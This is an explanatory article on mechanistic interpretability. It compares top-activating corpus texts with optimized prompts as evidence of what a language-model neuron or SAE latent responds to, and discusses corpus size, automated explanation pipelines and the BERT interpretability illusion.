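# Top-activating texts and optimized prompts as explanations of what a neuron in a language model responds to

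## What does it mean to say what a neuron responds to?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns probabilities to what comes next. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of such networks, try to work out how those values relate to the text. One common approach is to take a single neuron, find inputs on which its value is high, and look for what those inputs have in common. Researchers either search a large collection of existing text for the passages with the highest values, or construct an artificial text that raises the value as far as they can. The two procedures can produce quite different texts for the same neuron, so it helps to specify what each one computes before asking which to believe.

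### From a text to a number

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes attention as moving information between token positions within a layer, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) as processing the information at each position. Both add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream.

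Neurons in the usual sense sit inside the MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard MLP block as

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $h$ is the residual-stream vector at one position, the $W$s and $b$s hold numbers that the model learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. The inner part, $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, is a long vector, and each of its coordinates is one neuron. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the same definition. A neuron's activation is the number that this coordinate takes at a given token of a given text. In many current models the number can fall below zero as well as rise above it, and the two signs may go with different inputs, which is why *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron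 Basis* (2026) describes them separately. The positive side of one layer-16 neuron there carries the description "the word 'hot' or its variants", and the negative side of a layer-14 neuron has to do with the symbol for degrees Celsius.

An investigator can study any direction $v$ in the space of activation vectors by computing the projection $v \cdot h$. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ points along one axis. Barez and colleagues explain that the axes of the MLP's hidden layer still deserve some attention because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, so the model's computation distinguishes them from other directions. The residual stream has no such preferred axes.

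Most recent experiments use another kind of unit, which comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$, and training minimizes, on average over a large corpus,

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda_s$, pushes most entries of $z$ to zero at any one token. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent, which usually responds to fewer concepts than a neuron does. Many papers call latents "features", but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this word has come to refer to several different ideas. Here, "unit" means a neuron, an SAE latent or a direction.

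A unit has one activation per token, but comparing whole texts requires one number per text, $f(t)$, where $t$ is a token sequence. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), a study of prompt optimization for SAE latents, uses the activation at the last token. Another choice is the highest activation anywhere in the text. The two choices are closely related in a model that works from left to right, because the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The highest activation in a text is therefore the last-token activation of the same text cut off at that position.

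### Two summaries of one function

The function $f$ has a value for every possible token sequence, and there are far too many sequences to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{56}$ sequences of length 12. Both methods replace $f$ with a handful of inputs on which its value is high.

A corpus search fixes a collection of texts $D$ and a number $k$, and returns the $k$ texts in $D$ with the largest $f(t)$. These are the top-activating texts, and the largest value among them,

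$$M_D = \max_{t \in D} f(t),$$

is the corpus maximum. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, for example, took the top 64 texts from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection.

Prompt optimization drops the corpus and looks for

$$t^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{t \in V^n} f(t),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $V^n$ the set of all sequences of $n$ tokens. Every corpus text of length $n$ belongs to $V^n$, so $f(t^*)$ cannot lie below the highest activation among those texts. That holds for the true argmax only. Text is discrete and hard to optimize, and what a real search returns is the best sequence it happened to find, which may well fall short of the corpus maximum. Cardoso and colleagues accordingly divide the activation of each optimized prompt by the corpus maximum, so that a ratio above 1 means that the search beat the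 corpus.

Left to itself, the search tends to produce gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a fluency penalty and maximize

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

$H(t)$ is the cross-entropy of the text, which measures how improbable its tokens are on average, according to a language model that predicts each token from those before it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the activation must increase to offset a one-unit increase in $H(t)$.

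If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91. The average of these, 2.07, is the cross-entropy. Perplexity is its exponential, $e^{2.07} \approx 8$, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A single improbable token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. If the last token were a thousand times less probable, the cross-entropy would rise to 3.80 and the perplexity to about 45.

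Even ordinary short texts get high perplexity, because the model has little context to go on. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, to score 12-token slices of the Pile, and measured an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A perplexity of 121 would be very high for a long article, but it is only one standard deviation above the average for these slices. The researchers count prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as in-distribution, meaning they resemble the text the model trained on. This threshold is generous, about two standard deviations above the average, and many prompts below it still look strange to a human reader.

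### Six strings

An invented neuron illustrates the difference between the two summaries. In this example, each word counts as one token, and only the following six four-word strings activate the neuron. The corpus contains about 1.5 billion four-word strings.

| String | Activation | Occurrences in the corpus | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle kettle boil steaming | 9.6 | 0 | 9.5 |
| the steaming kettle boiled | 8.2 | 0 | 5.6 |
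| the kettle boiled over | 7.1 | 3 | 5.0 |
| bring water to boil | 5.0 | 410 | 3.8 |
| tempers began to boil | 3.4 | 60 | 4.3 |
| he signed the lease | 1.9 | 9,000 | 3.0 |

The overall maximum is the first string, which nobody has ever written, and the corpus maximum is "the kettle boiled over". The neuron is active at 9,473 places in the corpus, and about 95% of them are "he signed the lease". A list of the top 64 passages would leave out the lease, because it would be filled by three passages about overflowing kettles and 61 copies of the instruction to boil water.

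The fluency penalty adds another candidate, because the optimized prompt depends on the chosen value of $\lambda$, much as the corpus maximum depends on the corpus. With $\lambda = 0$, the search should return the doubled kettle. With $\lambda = 1$, the best string is "the steaming kettle boiled" ($8.2 - 5.6 = 2.6$), which is passable English but missing from the corpus. With $\lambda = 2$, it is "bring water to boil". As $\lambda$ grows further, the best string becomes the most probable text, regardless of how the neuron responds to it.

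The later layers receive an activation of 1.9 from this neuron far more often than they receive 7.1. An activation of 1.9 may be too weak to count as a response, but neither method tests whether such small values affect the model's output.

### Examples and explanations

Top-activating texts and optimized prompts are only examples. A person or another language model has to generalize from them to an explanation, which is a statement in words such as "this neuron responds to boiling liquids". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats every such statement as a hypothesis, to be judged by whether it makes good predictions, and says that researchers in the field have too often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. It is hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible by looking at the examples that suggested it.

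Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the range of inputs considered, so people can't settle whether it is correct until they agree on a range. Let $g(t)$ be the activation that someone who knows only the explanation would predict for $t$. The explanation is faithful over a range $R$ if $g(t)$ stays close to $f(t)$ for the texts in $R$, where closeness can be scored in several ways. "Boiling liquids" does well on the corpus strings where the invented neuron's activation is above 4. It fails over all the places in the corpus where the neuron is active, because it doesn't predict the activations on the leases. It gets the general direction right over all possible sequences, but doesn't predict that repeating "kettle" increases the activation.

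Real neurons behave like this too. Thompson and colleagues examined neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B and found that activations above 5 almost always come from phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", while many other prompts produce activations up to 5. "Phrases that introduce examples" therefore describes the higher activations fairly well but the rest poorly. In image models, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) compared automatic descriptions of neurons with random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images by activation. The descriptions matched the top 0.1% quite well, but the wider samples began to include images of other concepts, only slightly related to the description. This may be partly because the image collection did not contain many pictures of each higher-level concept.

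*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) studied neurons in a Llama language model using AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. It found that a neuron's activations on each topic form a roughly bell-shaped curve. These curves overlap little for the neurons that matter most to a topic, so a medium activation may correspond to a different topic from a high one. For less important neurons, the curves largely overlap.

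### Units that respond to several things

A unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input, such as the lease and the kettle, is polysemantic. Barez and colleagues give a stricter formal definition, which requires that the unit activate strongly for two distinct concepts and that changing those activations shift the model's behaviour with respect to both. Top-activating texts and optimized prompts provide evidence only about the first requirement.

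Superposition is a popular explanation for polysemantic neurons. On this account, the model represents more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. SAEs came into use largely as an attempt to separate the concepts that share neurons.

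The results of both methods depend heavily on where in the activation range the unrelated inputs lie. In the layer-10 neuron, they are mostly below 5, so any method that uses only the highest activations misses them. In neuron 1000 in layer 3 of the same model, unrelated inputs are mixed together at the top of the range. Thompson and colleagues got high activations from words like "modules" and "subsystem", from list markers such as "1:", and from the word "depending", and they could not decipher the pattern. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) had already reported a milder case in a much smaller language model, where a single optimized five-word input for a "race" neuron combined words from horse racing and motorbike racing. A single optimized prompt can combine several triggers in this way, or it can include only one and give no evidence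 of the others.

### The original argument from image models

The case for building inputs even when a corpus is available comes from work on images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) studied GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Pixel values can be changed by small amounts, so they could start from random noise and adjust the image in small steps that raised a neuron's activation. They then compared the results with photographs that activated the same neuron. For one neuron, the photographs suggested baseballs, but the optimized image suggested stripes. For others, the choice was between animal faces and snouts, clouds and fluffiness, or buildings and sky.

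Baseballs and their stitching seldom appear separately in ordinary photographs, so even a large set of top-activating baseball photographs cannot show which of the two the neuron depends on. The optimizer changes the image only where the change raises the activation, so it would add a round white ball only if the ball contributed to the activation. As the article puts it, optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Cardoso and colleagues apply the argument to text. If most passages about a concept in a corpus are in one language, the top-activating texts cannot show whether an SAE latent depends on the concept or on the language.

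Olah and colleagues also described what optimization loses. It generally yields one extremely positive example and, with some extra work, a very negative one, whereas a dataset contains varied examples at every level of activation. A single optimized image can also easily mislead. For one neuron, the image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so dog fur seemed a better description. The dataset photographs broadly supported this description, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to fur to activate the neuron. For another neuron, the same procedure produced images of cats, foxes and cars. These examples were chosen well as illustrations, but they do not measure how often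 either method misleads an interpreter.

The article also orders the methods by how strongly they constrain the image. Optimization without constraints produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in real life. Tighter constraints make the images more realistic but bring back the misleading correlations, and the dataset search is the most constrained method. The fluency penalty constrains a text search in much the same way. A language model assigns high probability to words that usually go together, so a search that rewards fluency also rewards some of the coincidences that optimization was supposed to remove.

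## How are the top-activating texts found and turned into an explanation?

The first step in a corpus search is to choose text, which should resemble what the model was built to handle. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model first trained on web pages. They therefore used both chatbot conversations, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and web pages, from a 10-billion-token subset of FineWeb. They cut the text into passages of at most 95 tokens. The standard header that comes before a user's first message took up 30 of these, which left at most 65 tokens for the text of a web page.

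Short passages take little compute to process and are easy to read, but they leave out earlier text that a unit might respond to. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in pieces of 256 tokens and recorded the activations of about 131,000 SAE latents per layer. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never activated. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5% never activated, presumably because some latents need a lot of preceding text.

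MLP neurons also depend on distant text. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each earlier token contributed to the activations of randomly chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activation only in the first three layers.

### One pass over the corpus

The model then processes the corpus once. It computes its neurons' activations anyway, so recording them for every neuron adds fairly little work. (SAE latents also require running the encoder.) For each unit, the program keeps a list of $k$ passages, ranked by the highest activation at any of their tokens. A new passage replaces the lowest-ranked one if its highest activation is greater. A passage that activates the unit at ten tokens still takes only one place. The memory needed depends on the number of units and on $k$, so the corpus can be as long as the computing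 budget allows.

Transluce, the research lab where Choi and colleagues did this work, says the search takes about 64 hours for all the neurons on two A100 processors. The resulting files take up 427 gigabytes, and other researchers can download them instead of repeating the search. The passages are real text, so the search needs no fluency penalty to keep them readable.

One list per neuron is not enough when activations can be negative. Choi and colleagues keep one list for the most positive activations and another for the most negative. For one neuron, the most positive passages mention the eastern Sierra and the east coast, while the most negative ones are about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Two lists may still be too few. Llama's MLP neurons are gated, which means that each activation is a product of two factors:

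$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot h)\,(w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The product is positive when $w_1 \cdot h$ and $w_2 \cdot h$ have the same sign. When both are negative, the activation is usually small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so these texts seldom appear in a list of the highest activations. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a viewer, GLUScope, that shows texts for each of the four sign combinations and how often each combination occurs. They report that the combinations have quite different functions in some neurons.

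The raw lists can also be repetitive, because web text is full of licence notices, page templates and copied articles. In the list for the invented kettle neuron, one instruction to boil water took up 61 of the 64 places. A simple fix is to compare the tokens leading up to each passage's highest activation and keep one passage from each set of matches. The text after that token can be ignored, since it cannot have affected the activation. Removing passages that are merely similar is riskier, because a loose filter would discard one of two passages that differ in one word but produce very different activations. Such pairs are excellent evidence about what the neuron depends on.

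### Writing the explanation

People used to read such lists themselves, and some still do. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 to read them and explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. According to the research group EleutherAI, the prompt listed a text one token per line, each followed by a tab and its activation. Bills and colleagues rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, which they scored by how well a model could use it to predict the activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

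Most later pipelines keep this design but change how they present the texts. A passage with a number after every token is hard to read, so Choi and colleagues leave the passage whole and put double curly brackets around the tokens with high activations. This gave better explanations than the list of tokens and numbers. Paulo and colleagues use angle brackets and list the activations after each passage. When they left the activations out, the median scores of the explanations fell by only about 0.01.

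Choi and colleagues also make more than one attempt at each explanation. They show the explainer, the model that writes the explanation, between 10 and 20 texts from a neuron's list, and repeat this 25 times with different selections. They keep the explanation that best predicts activations on held-out passages, mostly top-activating ones with a few random ones. This helps because explanations written from the same list can differ widely in how well they predict activations. The list for one layer-31 neuron included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian reply about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. One candidate explanation, about technical information and official documentation, scored 0.01, while another, about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

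A human expert also wrote explanations for 100 neurons, using the same texts, and could revise each explanation after seeing its score. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron and wrote three explanations on average. The automated explanations scored slightly higher, 0.61 against 0.55. The scoring model had been trained on automated explanations, which may have biased it towards them, but they also scored higher with a model that lacked this training, 0.38 against 0.34.

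The explainer may mistake the highlighting brackets for part of the text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the procedure for polysemantic neurons. One model drafts explanations from the top-activating texts, and another splits them into single conditions. The pipeline then groups similar conditions and rewrites one explanation per group over up to five rounds, using the scores as feedback. For a layer-5 neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the first draft was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final explanations mentions calculation. One of the six is about code with oddly placed or empty double curly brackets, which are most likely the highlighting marks. Paulo and colleagues instruct their explainer not to mention the marks.

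Liu and colleagues produced an average of about five explanations per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They used only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer they examined, so these averages may not hold for neurons in general.

Brackets also mark only where the activation is high, but the words that caused it may be much earlier in the passage. Arora and colleagues reuse Transluce's explainer but highlight the tokens that contributed most to the activation. They use this method to explain groups of neurons that play similar roles in a particular task.

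Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and their explanations, offers several explanation methods. One, *oai_token-act-pair*, adapts the method from Bills and colleagues. Another, *np_max-act-logits*, imitates a procedure used at Anthropic. It gives the explainer the 24 tokens around the highest activation, the token where it occurs, and the ten output tokens that the unit promotes most. For one unit, the most activating tokens were fragments such as "wydd" and "achta", the texts mentioned Welsh, Gaelic and Breton, and the promoted tokens included "Gael" and "Ireland". The explainer described the unit as related to Celtic languages and cultures. The promoted tokens made this easier to guess, but they show the unit's effect on the output, so the explanation is no longer purely about what the unit responds to.

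The explanation also depends on which model writes it. For one SAE latent in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, two models using this method gave the labels "con" and "science/tech". Both labels fit the passage displayed with them, which is about a study population "non-consecutively included". In its *fall update*, Neuronpedia replaced many of its labels for Gemma latents using a new explainer prompt for models that reason at length before they answer.

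### Texts from the rest of the range

A pipeline can also show the explainer texts with lower activations. This is easier for SAE latents than for neurons. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 latents are active at any one token, so a search of 10 million tokens yields at most 600 million nonzero values per SAE, and a program can store them all. Llama's 458,752 neurons are nearly always nonzero, giving about 4.6 trillion values over the same corpus. That is too many to store, so the program has to keep a histogram and a random sample of passages from each part of it. In both cases, the pass that finds the top texts can also supply examples from the full range of activations.

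Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each and compared three ways of choosing them: taking those with the highest activations, sampling at random from all activating passages, or taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. A second model then used each explanation to sort passages into activating and non-activating, a task on which guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. For one latent, the top passages produced an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect. Using passages from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy to the explanation, and accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

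For another latent, the wider sample led to a worse explanation. When the explainer saw only the top texts, it described the latent as responding to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and this explanation had an accuracy of 0.89. When it saw texts from the whole range, it gave a vague explanation about words next to prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Explanations from the wider samples did better on average across more than 500 latents. Explanations from the top texts were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more weakly activating ones. The test drew its activating passages equally from each tenth of the range, so weak activations counted heavily. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the most activating passages would not have shown the difference.

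Many pipelines still rely on the top texts. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice as using mostly the texts with the highest activations, plus some from other parts of the range. When they gave an explainer both activating texts and evidence about outputs, they used the top five sentences. Choi and colleagues use only top texts, but acknowledge that the behaviour a researcher wants to understand sometimes depends on lower activations.

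Researchers usually use random text only when they score an explanation. Choi and colleagues score each explanation on the 20 top-activating passages plus five random ones, to penalize explanations so broad that they predict activation almost everywhere. An explainer given only activating texts has no such check while it writes.

### How large the corpus has to be

A search cannot return a text that the corpus does not contain. Suppose that a trigger, meaning some kind of input that activates the unit, occurs with frequency $p$ per token, and that its occurrences are independent. The probability that a corpus of $N$ tokens contains none is

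$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

Neuronpedia's dashboards for a GPT-2 latent and a Llama 3.1 8B latent each use 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. The example command in Transluce's code samples one million passages. Excluding the repeated header, these contain at most 65 million tokens, far fewer than the 10 billion in the FineWeb subset. The table gives the probability of missing a trigger altogether.

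| Search | Tokens | Trigger once in 10 million tokens | Once in 100 million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia dashboards | 3.1 million | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| Transluce, example command | 65 million | 0.2% | 52% | 94% |
| Thompson and colleagues | 500 million | below 0.1% | 0.7% | 61% |

Even a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about 10,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training text, which could well be enough for the model to learn something specific about it. If a trigger occurs with probability $p$ per token, a search needs about $3/p$ tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one occurrence, or 3 billion tokens in this case.

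The real odds of finding the trigger are worse, because occurrences tend to cluster. An unusual name may appear ten times in one document and then not again for a long time. If every document that contains the trigger contains it ten times, there are a tenth as many independent chances to find it. The probability that 500 million tokens miss a one-in-a-billion trigger then rises from 61% to about 95%.

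Even a trigger that appears on the list may not be in the passages given to the explainer. If 5 of the 100 passages on a list contain a second trigger, a random selection of 10 misses all five 58% of the time, and a selection of 20 misses them 32% of the time. Repeating the selection 25 times makes it very likely that some prompt includes the second trigger, but if the pipeline keeps only one explanation, that explanation may still omit it.

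The same arithmetic applies to units that never activate during a search, which researchers often call dead. If a latent stays at zero throughout 10 million tokens, we can conclude only that it activates less than about three times per 10 million tokens of similar text, with 95% confidence and the same assumption of independence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activate some supposedly dead latents in Gemma 2. They started with descriptions based on the output tokens that each latent promotes, so they did not need a corpus passage that activated it.

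## What can top-activating texts get wrong?

A finite corpus may not contain everything that triggers a neuron, but top-activating texts can mislead even when it does. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied a language model that Google released in 2018. It compared the top-activating sentences for the same units in four corpora. Many units had an obvious pattern in each corpus, but the pattern changed from one corpus to the next.

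BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and the last layer's vector at that position, which has 768 coordinates, often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of these coordinates a neuron, so their neurons are not MLP neurons and have one activation per sentence. They used BERT-base without further training and computed vectors for 624,712 sentences. These were 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia texts, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

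For neuron 221, the top Quora questions are about the meaning of a song, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences begin with a date and report an event, such as an air battle in September 1940 or talks about a football stadium in June 2006. In the novels, somebody takes an object out of a bag or a pocket, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions could easily have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles.

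### Random directions look just as meaningful

To measure how common this is, the researchers had two annotators judge whether the sentences in each set of ten had a property in common, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

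| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. (The table seems to include each neuron for one corpus only, so this average must come from additional lists.)

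The samples are small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the experiment was reported without confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions, but the gap between top-activating and random sentences is too large to be due to chance.

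The random directions matter more than the changing patterns. Their lists looked just as coherent as the neurons' lists, even though the directions were chosen without regard to whether the model uses them. This undermines what researchers tend to infer from ten similar sentences, which is that the model uses the unit to represent whatever the sentences share. Finding a pattern in a list multiplies the odds that it came from a neuron rather than a random direction by 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98. That leaves the odds practically unchanged, so in this setting a coherent list is no evidence that the unit is meaningful.

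### Why the lists were coherent

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus most sentences came from using their vectors alone. The sentences farthest in a given direction will therefore be of one kind on Quora and another in novels.

The activations also differ in size between corpora. The researchers compared the ranges of the ten highest activations for each neuron and pair of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any sentence from the other. If two such corpora were merged, the top ten sentences would all come from one of them, and the list would miss the pattern in the other.

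The second cause is that BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences. The ten sentences farthest in any direction are often close to one another, so they tend to share a topic or a form whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one. The difference is statistically significant overall ($p = 0.0004$), but both overlaps are very small. This result supports the claim that local similarity contributes to the patterns, but hardly establishes the paper's conclusion that it is their main source.

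Unusual sentences also recur in many lists. The 1% of Quora questions that lie farthest from the others fill 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears in 56 of the 768 lists. These outliers do not fully explain the effect, which persisted when the researchers removed the farthest 1% or 10% of the questions.

The third cause is that people see patterns that are not there. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per list, while another found 1.6. Language models do this too. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) asked GPT-4 why an attention head helped activate a neuron on some prompts but not others. They had cut text from the start of each prompt as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. GPT-4 sometimes answered that the head was active on longer prompts, although the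 difference in length was often a by-product of the cutting.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The result does not imply that directions in BERT never have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept can appear in the vector space:

- A global concept has a direction along which sentences with the concept become more common, wherever in the space one starts.
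- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics may form a cluster, for example, without becoming steadily more common along any line through the space.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" used single tokens as stand-ins for concepts to look for global concepts, which hold across corpora, and dataset-level concepts, which hold within one. For each neuron, it divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. By chance, this should happen for $2/5! \approx 1.7\%$ of neuron-token pairs. The actual share was between 23% and 30% in any one corpus, but only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four.

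Even 1.9% is far above chance, because four independent corpora would all show a steady trend at random in fewer than one in ten million cases. Some global directions therefore exist. But most trends found in one corpus do not hold in all the others, so a researcher should not expect a trend from a single corpus to generalize.

Top-activating sentences are a poor way to find the global directions. The tokens with steady trends in the most neurons include the quotation mark and words such as "can" and "is", and a reader of ten sentences would hardly notice a gradual change in their frequency. A direction may also combine several global concepts. If it combines ten, each of the ten sentences might be about a different concept, and the list would appear to have no pattern.

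### How far the result carries over

The 768 coordinates belong to the vector that BERT's last layer outputs. The axes of this vector have no special role in the computation, unlike those of an MLP's hidden layer, so there was little reason to expect BERT's coordinates to do better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better, but the BERT study did not test any. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) reviews that study alongside work on MLP neurons.

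With a sentence vector, the annotators could also choose any property that the ten sentences shared, from topic to punctuation. When each token has its own activation, the explanation has to account for the particular tokens where the activation is high, so fewer accidental patterns fit.

A mixed corpus may also help. Neo and colleagues studied MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights strongly promote one particular token, such as "as" or "only". They selected the 20 top-activating prompts for each neuron from 10,000 prompts in the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. Each of their 50 sets of prompts came from at least two of these datasets, and 36 came from four or more. They argue that their approach may avoid the illusion because the corpus is diverse and these neurons probably behave more consistently than most.

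This is a reasonable argument for those neurons, because a pattern shared by prompts from code, books and academic papers is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of a single source. But Neo and colleagues did not compare separate corpora or random directions, and they acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text. The 62% figure from BERT suggests that this could be common. A mixed corpus would then give one list with one clear pattern, and the reader would not learn that the neuron's top texts from other sources look different. Keeping a separate list for each source would reveal this, and one pass over the corpus can produce all the lists.

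No one seems to have repeated the four-corpus comparison on a current model or on SAE latents. The closest modern counterpart to the random directions is in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while holding some parts at or near random values. The encoder determines what a latent responds to, so the most relevant version has a random encoder and learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds. A language model explained each latent from up to 15 top-activating texts, and the researchers scored the explanations with the sorting test from Paulo and colleagues. About 30% of the latents with random encoders had an accuracy above 0.7. The average for fully trained SAEs was 0.90.

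In a more widely quoted comparison from the same paper, a partly random SAE scores 0.88, almost level with the trained one. Its decoder stays close to its random starting values but its encoder is free to learn, so it is a weaker parallel to BERT's random directions. Judging by the 30% figure, random directions in a modern model can look meaningful too, though less often than in BERT. But the tests differ, because the BERT annotators only had to find a shared property, while these explanations had to predict new activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE latents from language models with random weights can also get surprisingly high scores.

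The kind of unit also matters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares 100 random SAE latents with 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and rates the latents as significantly more interpretable on average. Applying the BERT percentages to latents would therefore be a mistake.

*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, concludes that explanations should be tested on text from outside the distribution that produced them. Such a test can rule out "song titles" as an explanation of neuron 221. Shi and colleagues add that an explanation can pass this test even if the model doesn't use the neuron, because whether the model uses it is a separate, causal question.

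### Features that occur together

Changing the corpus does not help separate two features that occur together in every corpus. For example, Liu and colleagues used Transluce's method to obtain an explanation of one MLP neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. According to the explanation, the neuron activates on the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and Stillwater, and a university or a state abbreviation often comes before the name. All six cities have universities. The neuron might respond to smaller American cities, to university towns, or to any place name after a state or a university, and the top-activating texts fit all three about equally well.

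Suppose that a unit's activation depends only on feature $A$, and that a fraction $q$ of the texts with $A$ also contain $B$. All $k$ texts on the list will then contain both features with probability $q^k$. For a list of 20 texts, this probability is 36% if $q = 0.95$ and 82% if $q = 0.99$. With $q = 0.95$, the average list has one text without $B$, which an explainer could easily dismiss as noise.

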